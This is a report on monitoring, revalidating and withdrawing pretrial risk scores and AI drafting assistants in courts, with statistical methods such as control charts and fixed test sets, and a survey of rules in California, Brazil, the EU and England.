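The New Mexico figures are weak evidence of a trend, although they seem to show the PSA holding steady or improving. The 2024 sample goes back to 2017, so up to 46 percent of its cases could also have been in the 2021 study. If the PSA had started to fail in 2022, the older cases would have hidden some of the decline. The 2025 figures come from different districts, so the AUC of 0.71 doesn't mean that prediction improved in Bernalillo County. To detect a trend, a court should calculate the AUC separately for each year.

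The labels for these numbers can also mislead. Severson and Ferguson call an AUC between 0.64 and 0.71 "good", while the 2025 study, which cites the same 2013 benchmarks, calls 0.64 to 0.70 "fair". A judge who read only the summaries could think that an unchanged instrument had got worse.

### A rise that the AUC did not show

In Bernalillo County, the AUC for missed court stayed much the same even though the rate of missed court rose from 19.7 percent for cases opened before the pandemic to 29.7 percent for those opened during it and 33.5 percent for those opened afterwards. The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a change in the overall rate barely affects it.

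Severson and Ferguson think the main cause was a March 2022 order from the state's Supreme Court, which required status hearings for defendants who were not in custody. They counted 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023. More hearings give people more chances to miss one. If someone has a 10 percent chance of missing each hearing, the chance of missing at least one is 19 percent with two hearings and 34 percent with four.

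The order probably explains part of the rise, but the comparison can't show how much, because the "pandemic" period began two years before the order and cases also took longer. The 33.5 percent figure covers only cases that opened after May 5, 2023 and closed by the end of June, a small and unusually quick group. Severson and Ferguson advise the state to report these rates every year so it can link a change to its cause sooner.

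### Comparing groups

In Bernalillo County, the AUC for new crime was highest among Native American defendants, at 0.67. But after adjusting for differences such as time in the community, Severson and Ferguson found that Native American defendants had about 21 percent lower odds of a new charge than Hispanic defendants with the same score. This gap suggests that the PSA is not well calibrated across races, although Severson and Ferguson treat the similar AUCs across races as a sign that it is.

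The violence flag did worst among Black defendants, with an AUC of 0.53, against 0.59 among white defendants. The 99 percent confidence interval for Black defendants runs from 0.47 to 0.59, so the flag could be no better than chance for them or about as weak as it is for others. Only about 108 of the 1,690 Black defendants in the sample faced a new violent charge.

The statewide study couldn't help settle this because race was missing for 64.6 percent of its cases and only 78 people were recorded as Black. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases but could use only a fifth of them, partly because at least 40.5 percent lacked a jail release log. Some jails sent handwritten or badly scanned pages that software couldn't read.

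The researchers say the remaining data include only people whom courts had released, but their description of the sample lists only 83 percent as released before trial. They don't explain this discrepancy, which matters because a person in jail has little chance to miss court.

They did make one check that other courts should copy. They looked up outcomes by hand and compared them with the state's database. The two sources agreed in 99 percent of cases on missed court dates, 92.7 percent on new crime and 95.7 percent on violent crime. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because violent charges are rare and two sources that both usually record "none" will agree most of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

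kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The reported kappa for violent crime was 0.705, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 85 percent agreement. The records are usable, but they contain enough errors to obscure a small difference between groups.

In Multnomah County, the AUCs for missed court were 0.63 for white defendants, 0.61 for Black defendants and 0.64 for Hispanic defendants. Lovins and Magnuson don't give margins of error, so these gaps may be due to chance. The AUC for new crime differed more by type of offence. It was 0.63 in misdemeanour cases and 0.59 in felony cases, which they call weak. Felony cases last longer and have more hearings, which may be part of the reason. But the AUC was 0.64 in Bernalillo County, which uses the PSA only for felonies, so the instrument isn't weak for felonies everywhere.

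The Multnomah figures also seem inconsistent. Across the whole sample, 14.5 percent of people with the lowest missed-court score missed court, yet the rate was at least 16.8 percent at every score in both the misdemeanour and the felony charts. A combined rate can't be lower than both of the rates it combines, so either some cases belong to neither category or one of the charts is wrong. The county should find out which before it acts on the felony result.

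The county's violence flag shows that a flag can look informative but be almost useless. People with the flag were rearrested for violence at nearly twice the rate of people without it (10.1 percent against 5.8). But the PSA flagged only 485 of 7,077 people, and those 485 included only about 49 of the roughly 430 people who were rearrested for violence. The county had already decided not to show the flag to judges.

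### What revalidation leaves out

A revalidation tests the instrument but not the decisions made with it. Lovins and Magnuson say so and recommend separate studies of how the county's supervision affects people. The PSA predicts moderately well in most of these revalidations, but the Dane County trial found no detectable benefit from showing it to the commissioner.

Severson and Ferguson report that judges' release conditions matched the recommendations 79 percent of the time, but this rate doesn't show how many decisions the score changed. People who got stricter conditions than recommended were less likely to miss court, and people who got lighter ones were less likely to commit a new crime. Severson and Ferguson rightly warn against concluding that the judges' departures from the recommendations caused either pattern.

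Evidence from Indiana shows that worse prediction for a group doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions about it. Researchers found that the state's pretrial instrument predicted less well for Black defendants than for white ones. They compared release decisions with and without an assessment and found no evidence that its effect differed by race, though the study could have missed a small difference. A court that looked only at the AUCs, which measure how well the instrument predicts, would have assumed harm without checking the release decisions.

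After adoption, a court can keep testing the score's effect on decisions by withholding it in a random tenth of hearings. A court with 600 hearings a month would have 720 hearings a year without the score and 6,480 with it. The margin of error on the difference in agreement rates would be about 3.5 percentage points, so the court would probably notice if an effect as large as Dane County's (5.6 points) disappeared, as the influence of Virginia's score did. Detecting a change in rearrests would take much longer.

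### California's validation law

The California Legislature's *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered* (2019) requires every agency that uses a pretrial risk instrument to validate it at least once every three years. An earlier draft required validation every six months, which would have left small counties with very few closed cases to test. Agencies must use their own most recent data or, if they have none, data from a similar place in the state. They must test for accuracy and for bias by gender, race and ethnicity, and publish the instrument's questions, weights and validation studies.

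The law also requires a yearly report from the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts. The report must include each instrument's accuracy by group and the share of cases in which the judge departed from the recommendation. It goes further than most revalidations because it covers what judges did. But the law sets no minimum AUC and has no rule for what an agency must do if its instrument fails.

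Few California courts provide data for the yearly report. All 58 of the state's trial courts use risk instruments, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). But the duty to report depends on funding, and the Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024) found that only the 17 courts in a state pilot programme had the systems to meet it. Four of these had stopped sending case-level records because of problems with their systems. Los Angeles had also paused in January 2023 for a software upgrade and had not resumed almost two years later. That left 12 of the 58 courts sending records. The report also omits the required breakdown by postcode, because about 66 percent of cases had no postcode.

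These figures concern the yearly report and don't show how many agencies have validated their instruments on time. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page gives the first deadline as July 2021, six months after the original law's deadline, and offers validation studies for the four instruments used in the pilot. Some agencies rely on these studies. Calaveras County Probation's *SB 36 Pretrial Release* page, for example, refers readers to the council's website for its validation studies and data. This is sensible for a small county, but if a study pools several counties, good results in a large one can hide failure in a small one.

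### Control charts

When a tool is revalidated every three years, a problem can go unnoticed for most of that time. Multnomah County published its first local validation of the PSA two and a half years after adopting it, and Bernalillo County's first came after about four years.

A control chart, which comes from factory quality control, is a faster check. The court plots a rate every month and investigates if it falls outside limits set in advance. If *p* is the normal rate and *n* is the number of cases a month, the usual limits are

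*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard deviation (sigma) of the monthly rate, which is how much the rate typically varies by chance. Suppose a court releases 400 people a month and police normally rearrest 28 percent of them. Sigma is then 2.2 percentage points, and the limits are about 21 and 35 percent. The rate would fall outside those limits by chance about once in 25 to 30 years.

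Limits that cause so few false alarms are also slow to detect a real change. If the true rearrest rate rises to 32 percent, each month's rate has only about a one in eight chance of exceeding the upper limit, and the court would wait about eight months on average for an alarm. By then police would have rearrested about 128 more people than usual. Two-sigma limits (23.5 and 32.5 percent) would cut the wait to between two and three months but would cause a false alarm about every 20 months.

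A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small rises sooner by adding them up. Each month the court subtracts 30 percentage points, halfway between the normal rate and the rate it wants to catch, from that month's rate. It adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero, and investigates when the total passes 6 percentage points. If the monthly rates are 33, 31, 29 and 34 percent, the total is 3, 4, 3 and then 7, which triggers an alarm in the fourth month although no month reached 35 percent. On average, this chart would detect a rise to 32 percent in about four months, with a false alarm less than once in 40 years.

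Large changes are easier to catch. Bernalillo County had about 310 usable cases a month. If its missed-court rate had jumped from 19.7 to 29.7 percent all at once, an ordinary three-sigma control chart would have had about a 90 percent chance of triggering an alarm in the first month.

An alarm shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause. The missed-court rate could rise because the score has stopped working, judges are releasing riskier people or the court has added hearings. A court should also chart the release rate, the number of hearings per case and the share of records with missing data. It can allow for changes in the mix of defendants by plotting the actual number of missed dates minus the number expected from the defendants' scores.

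Charts for small groups are much less informative. For a group with 40 releases a month, the three-sigma limits around 28 percent would be about 7 and 49 percent. Ten separate charts would also produce about ten times as many false alarms as one.

### Late outcomes and repeated looks

At the end of January, the court can't yet plot rearrests among the people it released that month, because many of those rearrests will happen later. In the statewide New Mexico study, cases ended an average of 114 days after release. Using only closed cases doesn't solve the problem, because the latest months would then contain mostly cases that closed quickly, as in the early figures from Iowa.

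Following everybody for the same time, such as 60 days from release, is fairer. The results arrive sooner but contain fewer events. Suppose police rearrest 12 percent of people within 60 days, and this rate rises to 13.7 percent when the full rate rises from 28 to 32 percent. A three-sigma chart would then take about 30 months on average to detect the 60-day rise, and a CUSUM chart about nine. A court could run a 60-day chart to catch sudden changes and a chart of complete outcomes to catch slow ones.

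Courts can also raise false alarms by testing their data too often. Suppose a court reruns an ordinary significance test every month on all its data so far and acts the first time the result is significant at the 5 percent level. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent at the first test but rises to about 19 percent over ten tests.

Sequential tests limit the risk of false alarms from repeated checks. In a simple version, the court keeps a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.32/0.28 (1.143) for each person police rearrest and by 0.68/0.72 (0.944) for each person they don't. If the true rearrest rate is still 28 percent, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the court checks. A month with 128 rearrests among 400 people multiplies the score by about 4.7, so two such months would raise it from 1 to about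 22 and trigger an alarm.

This test works best for a question with a clear starting date, such as whether rearrests rose after a new bail law. It works poorly for open-ended monitoring because each normal month multiplies the score by about 0.22. After a year of normal rates, the score would be so close to zero that it would take more than a year of raised rates to recover. A CUSUM chart avoids this because its total can't fall below zero.

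### Rerunning a fixed test after a model update

A language-model assistant can change overnight when the supplier replaces the model, and the supplier may not tell the court. Fixed test sets are the quickest way to find out what changed. The court writes, say, 200 tasks with known answers, such as summarising a closed case or finding the leading authority on a point of law, and runs them before and after each update. The Princeton study of invented citations used the same idea to compare generations of ChatGPT.

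The court should compare the two versions task by task. Suppose the old model gets 180 of 200 tasks right and the new one gets 168. If the court treats the results as two separate samples, the drop from 90 to 84 percent could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). But if the new model fixed 8 of the old one's mistakes and made 20 new ones, the comparison depends only on those 28 tasks, and a split as uneven as 20 to 8 is less likely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.04). Lawyers can also review the 20 new failures for patterns. If most of them involve housing law, the eviction court has a serious problem that an overall score would have hidden.

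A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so before testing a new version, the court should run the old one twice and count how many answers change between right and wrong. It should test the complete system, including the legal database and the hidden instructions, since a change to either can affect the drafts. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, a small weekly test can reveal them.

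A test set becomes less reliable over time, because a new statute can make a correct answer wrong and a supplier that sees the tasks can tune the model to pass them. The court should keep the tasks private and replace some each year, while leaving enough unchanged to compare versions of the model.

### Checking real drafts

A fixed test can't show how the assistant handles the questions judges actually ask, so experts should also review a random sample of real drafts. As with seeded errors, finding no serious error in a small sample doesn't show that such errors are rare. If reviewers find none in *n* drafts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 6 percent after a month with 50 drafts and 0.5 percent after a year with 600. Monthly reviews are therefore useful for finding new kinds of error, but the court has to combine many months of results to measure how common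 errors are.

Software can check the citations in every draft. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 citations a month and 1 percent of them normally fail the check. An alarm set at the upper three-sigma limit would go off above 1.9 percent, so if the underlying failure rate jumped to 2 percent, the alarm would have about an even chance of going off in the first month. But invented citations tend to cluster in the same drafts, so the monthly rate varies more than the formula assumes and causes extra false alarms. Counting the drafts that contain at least one bad citation is safer.

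The court should check the citations in both the assistant's drafts and the rulings judges sign. If bad citations rise in the drafts but not in the rulings, the assistant has got worse and the judges are catching its errors. If they rise in the rulings while the drafts stay the same, the judges' review has weakened. The court can then seed drafts with deliberate errors to find where the review is missing them.

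### Reports from judges and parties

Judges, clerks, lawyers and parties will notice errors that testing missed. A useful report form has fields for the draft, the model version, what was wrong, who noticed it and whether the judge had already signed. People outside the court should be able to use it too, since opposing lawyers found the errors in both US orders withdrawn in 2025.

The number of errors reported is a poor measure of the number that occur. Reports may double because the assistant got worse or because the court added a button that makes reporting easier. Few reports will come from people without lawyers.

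Having experts review a random sample of rulings can show how many errors go unreported. Suppose judges and parties report 30 errors in three months. Experts check a random tenth of the rulings from that period and find 12 errors, 3 of which somebody had already reported. This suggests that people reported about a quarter of the errors and that there were about 120 in total. With only 12 errors in the sample, the share reported could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 53 percent, so the court should repeat the review before relying on the figure.

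No court appears to publish such results regularly for a language-model assistant. New Mexico and Multnomah County publish their revalidations, and California publishes yearly data on risk scores, but courts release far less about the tools that draft text. A court could start by publishing a one-page report every three months with the model version, the test score before and after each update, the share of drafts and rulings with bad citations, and the number of errors found by experts and the public. Brazilian courts must already log use of these tools automatically, so they have some of the data they need.

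## Deciding to change, limit or withdraw a system

A court that monitors an AI tool will sooner or later get a bad result. Responding well is easier if the court has already settled who decides what to do and how bad a result must be to justify changing, limiting or withdrawing the tool.

### Who can stop a tool

Who can change, limit or withdraw a tool depends on how it was adopted. A Kentucky statute requires judges to consider the risk score, so only the legislature can remove that duty. A county that adopted a score by local agreement can drop it by local agreement, but someone has to call a meeting to do so.

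An individual judge can usually stop paying attention to a system's scores, as many of Virginia's judges seem to have done over the years. This is a poor substitute for withdrawing the system, because staff continue to prepare the scores and a defendant's treatment depends on whether his judge still reads them.

Authority over language-model assistants is more scattered, because courts rent them. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, describe a contract between the Los Angeles County Superior Court and Learned Hand, a company that sells an AI clerk for judges. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the court's technology advisory committee, did not know until recently that the tool might eventually be used outside civil cases. She said that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. The tool runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google,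 any of which could replace a model without asking the court. To act on a bad result, such a court needs a contract that gives it notice of updates, access to its own logs and a right to end the contract early.

### Setting triggers before the results arrive

A trigger is a result that the court has agreed in advance will lead to a particular action. To set one for a trial of an AI tool, the court first chooses *m*, the smallest benefit that would justify keeping the tool. It then compares *m* with the range of effects consistent with the data. The court withdraws the tool if the whole range is below *m* and keeps it if the whole range is above *m*.

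The final figures from Dane County show that the PSA might have reduced new crime by as much as 1.5 percentage points or raised it by as much as 3.5. If the county had required a reduction of at least 2 points, the trial would have ruled that out and the county would have withdrawn the PSA. If it had required 1 point, the result would have been inconclusive. Both standards are reasonable, but a supporter who has read the final report could choose 1 point and call for patience, while a critic could choose 2 and call for withdrawal. Neither standard is a good basis for the decision if people choose it after seeing the results.

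Costs can help set *m*. Suppose each score sheet takes $20 of staff time and the county values preventing a new crime at $4,000. The sheet pays for itself if it prevents one crime in 200 hearings, a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. No trial in a county of Dane's size could test for a reduction that small. Even narrowing the margin of error from 2.5 points to 1 point would take about six times as many cases, or more than 15 years of hearings.

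Inconclusive results are therefore likely, and the court has to decide beforehand what it will do if it gets them. Keeping the tool is a defensible default if it is cheap and the trial has ruled out serious harm. For an assistant that drafts final orders, a safer default is for permission to expire on a fixed date unless the court renews it. Otherwise, an unproven tool can stay in use for years because nobody raised the matter.

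Rare but serious errors need a different kind of trigger. Suppose judges sign 300 AI-assisted rulings a month, and the court will tolerate an invented authority in one ruling per 1,000. The court could agree to suspend AI drafting in any month in which two or more signed rulings contain an invented authority. At the tolerated rate, chance alone would cause a suspension about once in 27 months. If the true rate rose to 1 percent, the court would have an 80 percent chance of suspending the tool in the first month.

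A court should act on some events without waiting for statistics. If a man is in jail because his score sheet listed another man's conviction, the court should correct his case that day and look for others like it.

### Matching the change to the fault

Withdrawal is only one of the choices, and often a smaller change fits the evidence better:

| What the court finds | Possible change | Example |
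|---|---|---|
| The score ranks people well but its percentages are out of date | Refit or rescale it | Text reminders have lowered everyone's risk of missing court |
| The score ranks people well but recommends the strict option too often | Move the threshold | Dane County's framework recommended cash bail more often than the commissioner set it |
| One part of the output misleads | Change the display | Multnomah County does not show judges the violence flag |
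| Judges hand over decisions or skip checks | Train them | Pakistan's targeted course taught judges to check answers against sources |
| Errors cluster in one kind of case | Narrow the tasks | A new model fails mainly on housing law |
| Serious harm may be under way | Suspend the tool and investigate | Signed orders contain invented cases |
| The tool brings no worthwhile benefit after changes | Withdraw it | Judges decide equally well without it |

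Moving a threshold is the easiest change to make to a risk score because it needs no new model. It is also a choice about how many people to jail, so the people responsible for that policy should make it, not the analysts who maintain the formula.

A court that suspends a tool should set a condition for ending the suspension, such as two passes on the fixed test and a clean sample of 100 drafts. Without a condition, the court may switch the tool back on when complaints die down.

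A court that makes a change after an unusually bad month can easily misjudge whether the change worked, because a more ordinary month is likely to follow anyway. If 28 percent of released defendants are normally rearrested and chance raises the figure to 35 percent one month, the next month's figure will probably be near 28 percent even if the court's new training did nothing. To tell whether the training helped, the court would have to give it to some randomly chosen judges first and compare their results with those of the other judges.

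A court that doubts a score could test withdrawal in the same way, by not showing the score in a random half of hearings for a year. It could then drop the score with some confidence if nothing gets worse, or learn what the score was helping with if something does.

### What Dane County did with its results

Dane County began using the PSA in every eligible in-custody case on January 3, 2020, four years before the trial's final report. In the memo announcing the change, Clark-Bernhardt linked it to the end of the trial's assignment period and cited no findings. She wrote that the pretrial subcommittee of the county's justice council would keep monitoring the tool and would review in 2020 the framework that turns scores into recommendations.

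The adoption is understandable, since the assignment period was always due to end, the follow-up would take two more years, and staff already knew how to produce the sheets. But the county could have kept withholding the sheet from a random tenth of hearings, or extended its use only until the results came in. Instead it made the PSA routine without setting a date to decide whether to keep it. It also lost its comparison group two months before the pandemic shut the courts, so it can't tell whether the score's effect changed afterwards.

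The Dane County Community Justice Council could not act on the results when they arrived in January 2024. According to its *2024 Year in Review*, it had been on hiatus for over a year because it lacked staff, and its subcommittees, including the one that had agreed to monitor the PSA, could not meet. The council did hold a session to hear the findings. The *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool used in the county's release decisions, notes that the study found no harmful effects, and describes the work with Harvard as contributing to "ongoing discussions". It doesn't mention what became of the promised review of the framework.

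The subcommittee has since resumed work. Its May 2025 leaflet, the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Pretrial Services Subcommittee* (2025), states that the PSA had no effect in the county. The leaflet also lists the subcommittee's duties under a county ordinance, which include finding ways to lower the pretrial population and publishing court appearance rates, but not deciding whether to keep a risk score. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *Pre-Trial Services Subcommittee Minutes* (2025) list no action items for the October meeting.

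In February 2026 the county won a place in a national programme that will give it 12 months of outside help to review its whole pretrial system. WisPolitics' *Dane County* (2026), the county's announcement, promises a plan with clear goals and performance measures but doesn't mention the PSA. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, supports the programme. That is a reason to read the programme's advice on risk scores with care, though the foundation also worked with the county on the trial that found no benefit.

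No decision to keep or drop the PSA appears to be public. Keeping it would be defensible, since the trial found no harm and the sheet made the commissioner's bail amounts more consistent in the first year. But the county tested the PSA to find out whether it improved outcomes, and it should explain why the result has not changed its practice. The review now under way is a good opportunity to give a reason for keeping the sheet, to rewrite the framework so that it recommends cash less often and test that version, or to stop using the PSA.

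### A change of instrument and a withdrawal

Multnomah County, Oregon, switched its risk instrument to the PSA. After a change like this, much of the earlier evidence no longer applies, because the old validation results don't cover the new formula.

A court can limit this loss by scoring the same people with both instruments before it switches. If the two recommend different things for 200 of 1,000 past defendants, the switch can improve or worsen decisions only for people like those 200, so the court should study them first. Many will have outcomes on record because judges released them. The selective labels problem arises again for those who were detained, so the court should check the outcomes of similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

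Withdrawals with published reasons are easier to find in related fields than in courts. The Associated Press reported in June 2022 that Oregon's child-welfare agency would stop using an algorithm that helped hotline workers choose which families to investigate. The agency told staff it wanted to reduce disparities in who was investigated, and moved to a different structured method. The decision came weeks after the Associated Press reported racial disparities in the results of a similar tool in Pennsylvania. Evidence of a fault in one tool is a good reason to test a similar one, but it doesn't show that the similar tool has the same fault.

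In February 2020, a month after Dane County extended the PSA, the Pretrial Justice Institute, a US reform group that had promoted risk scores for years, withdrew its support for them. It argued that the scores rest on data shaped by racial inequality. A null result in a trial would neither confirm nor refute this objection of principle. A court that accepts the objection should withdraw its score however well the score predicts, so it should decide whether to accept the objection before paying for a trial.

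### Pilots in Los Angeles and the Crown Court

Los Angeles began its pilot of Learned Hand in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. Six civil judges and their research attorneys use the tool to do research, summarize motions and help with tentative rulings, provisional decisions that parties can argue against. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that the pilot should run into early 2027 and that judges must review and edit any draft before it becomes a tentative ruling.

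In England, the government announced on June 9, 2026 that it would trial AI legal assistants in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. The announcement, the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, describes assistants for research and case analysis, and a separate tool to help judges find cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) reported that the assistants had not yet been developed, and the Law Gazette reported that the ministry had yet to confirm dates or participants.

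| | Los Angeles | Crown Court, as announced in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Research, summaries, draft tentative rulings | Research, case analysis, scheduling |
| Users | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Judges, lawyers and court staff, not yet named |
| Measures of success | Quarterly check against what the court expects of a law clerk | Productivity and shorter waits |
| Comparison group | None announced | None announced |
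| Disclosure to parties | Only if AI wrote the whole document | No rule announced |
| Publication of results | No commitment announced | No commitment announced |

The Los Angeles court told Mihalovich and Johnson that it expects accurate research, sound analysis, neutral writing and reliable work. Those are the right qualities, but officials would not detail the criteria for extending the tool to criminal and family cases. The contract already allows for criminal motions to suppress evidence and to seek relief after conviction. It would also permit work on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased, but the court's chief executive denied any plan for such work.

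Riverside County is testing the same product with seven attorneys, who mostly use it for research memos. The court's chief executive, Jason Galkin, said that "there is no set criteria for what expansion might look like" because the court doesn't yet know if expansion is likely. This is reasonable for a first look at a $10,000 product. But the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, had already proposed in an email that the court start with one common motion and then "expand quickly once we earn our stripes". Without criteria, it is hard for a court to judge whether a product has performed well enough to justify expanding its use.

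Accounts of the Los Angeles pilot also conflict on whether it uses live cases. A court spokesperson said testing uses motions the court has already decided. That is hard to reconcile with a rule about editing drafts before they become tentative rulings, and the contract allows testing on live cases. The difference matters to the parties, but both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know about the testing.

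Decided motions are a good place to start testing, because each already has a ruling for comparison. Lawyers could grade the assistant's draft and the original ruling without knowing which is which. This tests only the assistant. To test judges who use it, the court would need to give them shadow files, some with a draft and some without.

With only six judges, the court should choose at random which motions in each judge's caseload are decided with the tool. Even then, the pilot could miss an important effect. If the judges decide 150 motions with the tool and 150 without it, and the tool cuts the share of rulings with a serious error from 10 to 5 percent, the pilot has less than a 40 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The chance of detecting an increase from 5 to 10 percent would be similarly low. The court can use a pilot like this to find common faults and measure time saved,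 but not to show that the tool is safe for criminal cases.

The English trials can more easily be designed well because they haven't started on a fixed plan. The ministry says it will first test the assistants in "highly controlled environments", and Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, has asked it to publish the evaluations. The ministry could then introduce the assistants at a few Crown Court centres at a time, in random order, and use the centres still waiting as a comparison group.

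The ministry's stated aims could mislead it, though. Suppose 100 cases each take 12 months to be heard, and a scheduling tool cuts the wait to 8 months for the 80 simple ones but raises it to 18 for the 20 complicated ones. The average wait falls to 10 months, while defendants and victims in a fifth of cases wait 50% longer. The ministry should therefore report the longest waits as well as the average. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a wider weakness in the field. The review it covers found that evaluators were measuring the efficiency of justice-system AI but not whether it helps people with legal problems.

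The scheduling tool may also take on more tasks. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told a parliamentary committee that AI might in time predict which cases will "crack", meaning end without a full trial, usually because the defendant pleads guilty. Law Gazette's *The lady chief justice says she expects 'enormous opportunities'* quotes her comparing such work to laundry, which AI could do so that judges are free for the art. But if the court gives a defendant a later trial date because software expects him to plead guilty, the prediction becomes performative, meaning it can affect the outcome it predicts. The extra wait may push him towards a plea, especially if he is in custody.

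### Rules that require review

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary in England and Wales set out its approach on October 9, 2026, in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Judges may use AI as support but may not let it decide cases. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the statement as requiring the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web.

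The statement also requires a steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, to assess each new product or use before it goes ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. Judges and staff can take concerns to the group. The approach stays under review as technology changes and as pilots reveal new risks. Because this general promise of review sets no date or level of error that would force a decision, the group can act quickly but can also put a decision off.

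In its pilots, the judiciary measured how much human checking the tools needed, and publishing those figures would show other courts whether the duty to verify every output is realistic. The statement must also fit the ministry's plans. In separate guidance, the judiciary warns judges against using AI for legal research or analysis, as the law firm Wiggin notes in *AI and the Judiciary*, yet the Crown Court assistants are meant for research and case analysis. The warning may make more sense for public chatbots than for a tested tool. If so, the judiciary should make that clear in the guidance.

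Brazil's rules come closer to specifying when a court must change or withdraw a system. Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, requires regular audits and continuous monitoring of high-risk systems. If a system shows discriminatory bias, the court must suspend, correct or remove it. If the bias can't be eliminated, the court must stop using the system and write a report explaining why. The resolution also forbids courts to base rulings on systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending, which would appear to rule out much of what US risk instruments do.

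The Brazilian rule covers bias but not lack of benefit, so a system that treats every group equally and improves nothing could stay in use indefinitely. A court could close this gap by applying the same rule, with a written report, to any system that has not been shown to help by a set date.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from rulings, are not high-risk, and tools that only improve work a person has already finished may also be excluded. The supplier of a high-risk system must make human oversight possible, which includes helping the overseer to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or stop the system. The supplier must also collect data on the system's performance after the sale. The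 court must assign competent people to oversee the system and must monitor its operation. If the system may endanger fundamental rights, the court must suspend it and alert the supplier and the authorities.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027, so a court should confirm which date applies and should not rely on the Act to protect the parties before then. The Act doesn't set an error rate at which a court must stop using a system. It requires that the overseer be able to intervene, but doesn't specify how to check that she does so when she should.

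Ho and Martin propose a different safeguard, a secure sandbox where judges can try the newest models under the judiciary's own control. This would suit testing assistants better than rules written for a fixed product, because the court could rerun its tests whenever a model changed. Somebody would still need the power to act on the results.

### Judges' independence and the parties' claim to know

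The records that would best show whether a tool works also show how individual judges think. A log of overrides, drafts and checking times could help a court president put pressure on a judge who rules against the government, or push a slow but careful judge to sign more drafts. The English government defers to the judges on AI in the courts. Asked about the subject in December 2025, the minister Baroness Levitt replied that "the independent judiciary have their own procedures and policies", according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). The EU's AI Act similarly bars market regulators from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

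Small samples are another reason for caution. If 16 of 100 people a judge released got into trouble, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 23 percent. A ranking of judges based on such figures would mostly reflect luck. Angelova and colleagues had far more cases and still could not reliably rate each judge.

Independence protects a judge's decisions from pressure, but it doesn't require secrecy about the tool. A court can publish results for all its judges together, give each judge her own figures in private, and forbid their use in promotion or discipline. Researchers outside the court could hold the detailed records. This arrangement works least well when a judge does badly year after year. If she misses most of the serious errors in repeated shadow files, a senior judge should be able to restrict her use of the assistant without limiting her power to decide cases.

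A party to a case may instead want to know whether AI affected the ruling in his case, so that he can check it for AI's typical mistakes or challenge them on appeal. In Los Angeles he will seldom find out. The policy requires disclosure only when AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who changes one sentence of an AI draft doesn't have to disclose that AI was used. Under state rules, judges should consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but they don't have to disclose it.

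The court's best argument against disclosure is that judges have always had help. Its spokesman, Rob Oftring, compared the tool to the research attorneys and law clerks who summarise and draft for judges, and courts don't announce which clerk wrote a first draft. A party can challenge the reasons in a ruling regardless of who or what drafted them. If courts did disclose, losing parties might appeal over the label instead of the reasoning, and judges might hide their use of the tool to avoid such appeals.

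The comparison with clerks fails in two ways. A judge knows her clerk and can question how he reached a conclusion, while an AI assistant may fail in ways that neither judge nor clerk recognises. And one faulty model can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of rulings. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, worries that a proposed ruling will influence a judge who reads it before forming her own view. This concern applies whether the draft comes from a clerk or an AI assistant, and the published reasons may not show the influence.

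English rule-makers are asking more of witnesses than of judges. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council has recommended that people declare AI use in preparing witness statements and expert reports. The difference is arguably justified, because a witness statement is valuable only as the witness's own account, while a ruling can be tested against the law and the file. But a litigant who has to declare his side's use of AI could fairly ask why the court does not have to declare its own.

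As a compromise, Brazil logs the use of AI automatically but lets judges decide whether to mention it in their rulings. The EU's AI Act goes further and will require users of high-risk systems to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

A sensible disclosure rule would depend on what the tool did. Every court should publish a list of its tools, with the tasks and kinds of case each is allowed for and its latest test results. Publishing this list would hardly affect judges' independence, because it covers the court's equipment and not anyone's deliberations. The court should also tell the parties in a case if the judge saw a risk score, or if an assistant proposed the result or supplied the reasons. It doesn't need to tell them about a grammar check.

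### When the rules change between two cases

Every improvement to a tool means that some people are treated differently from similar people assessed earlier. When Virginia raised its cut-off by three points in July 2004, a defendant who scored two points above the old cut-off would have been recommended for an alternative to jail in July but not in June, even though nothing about him or his offence had changed.

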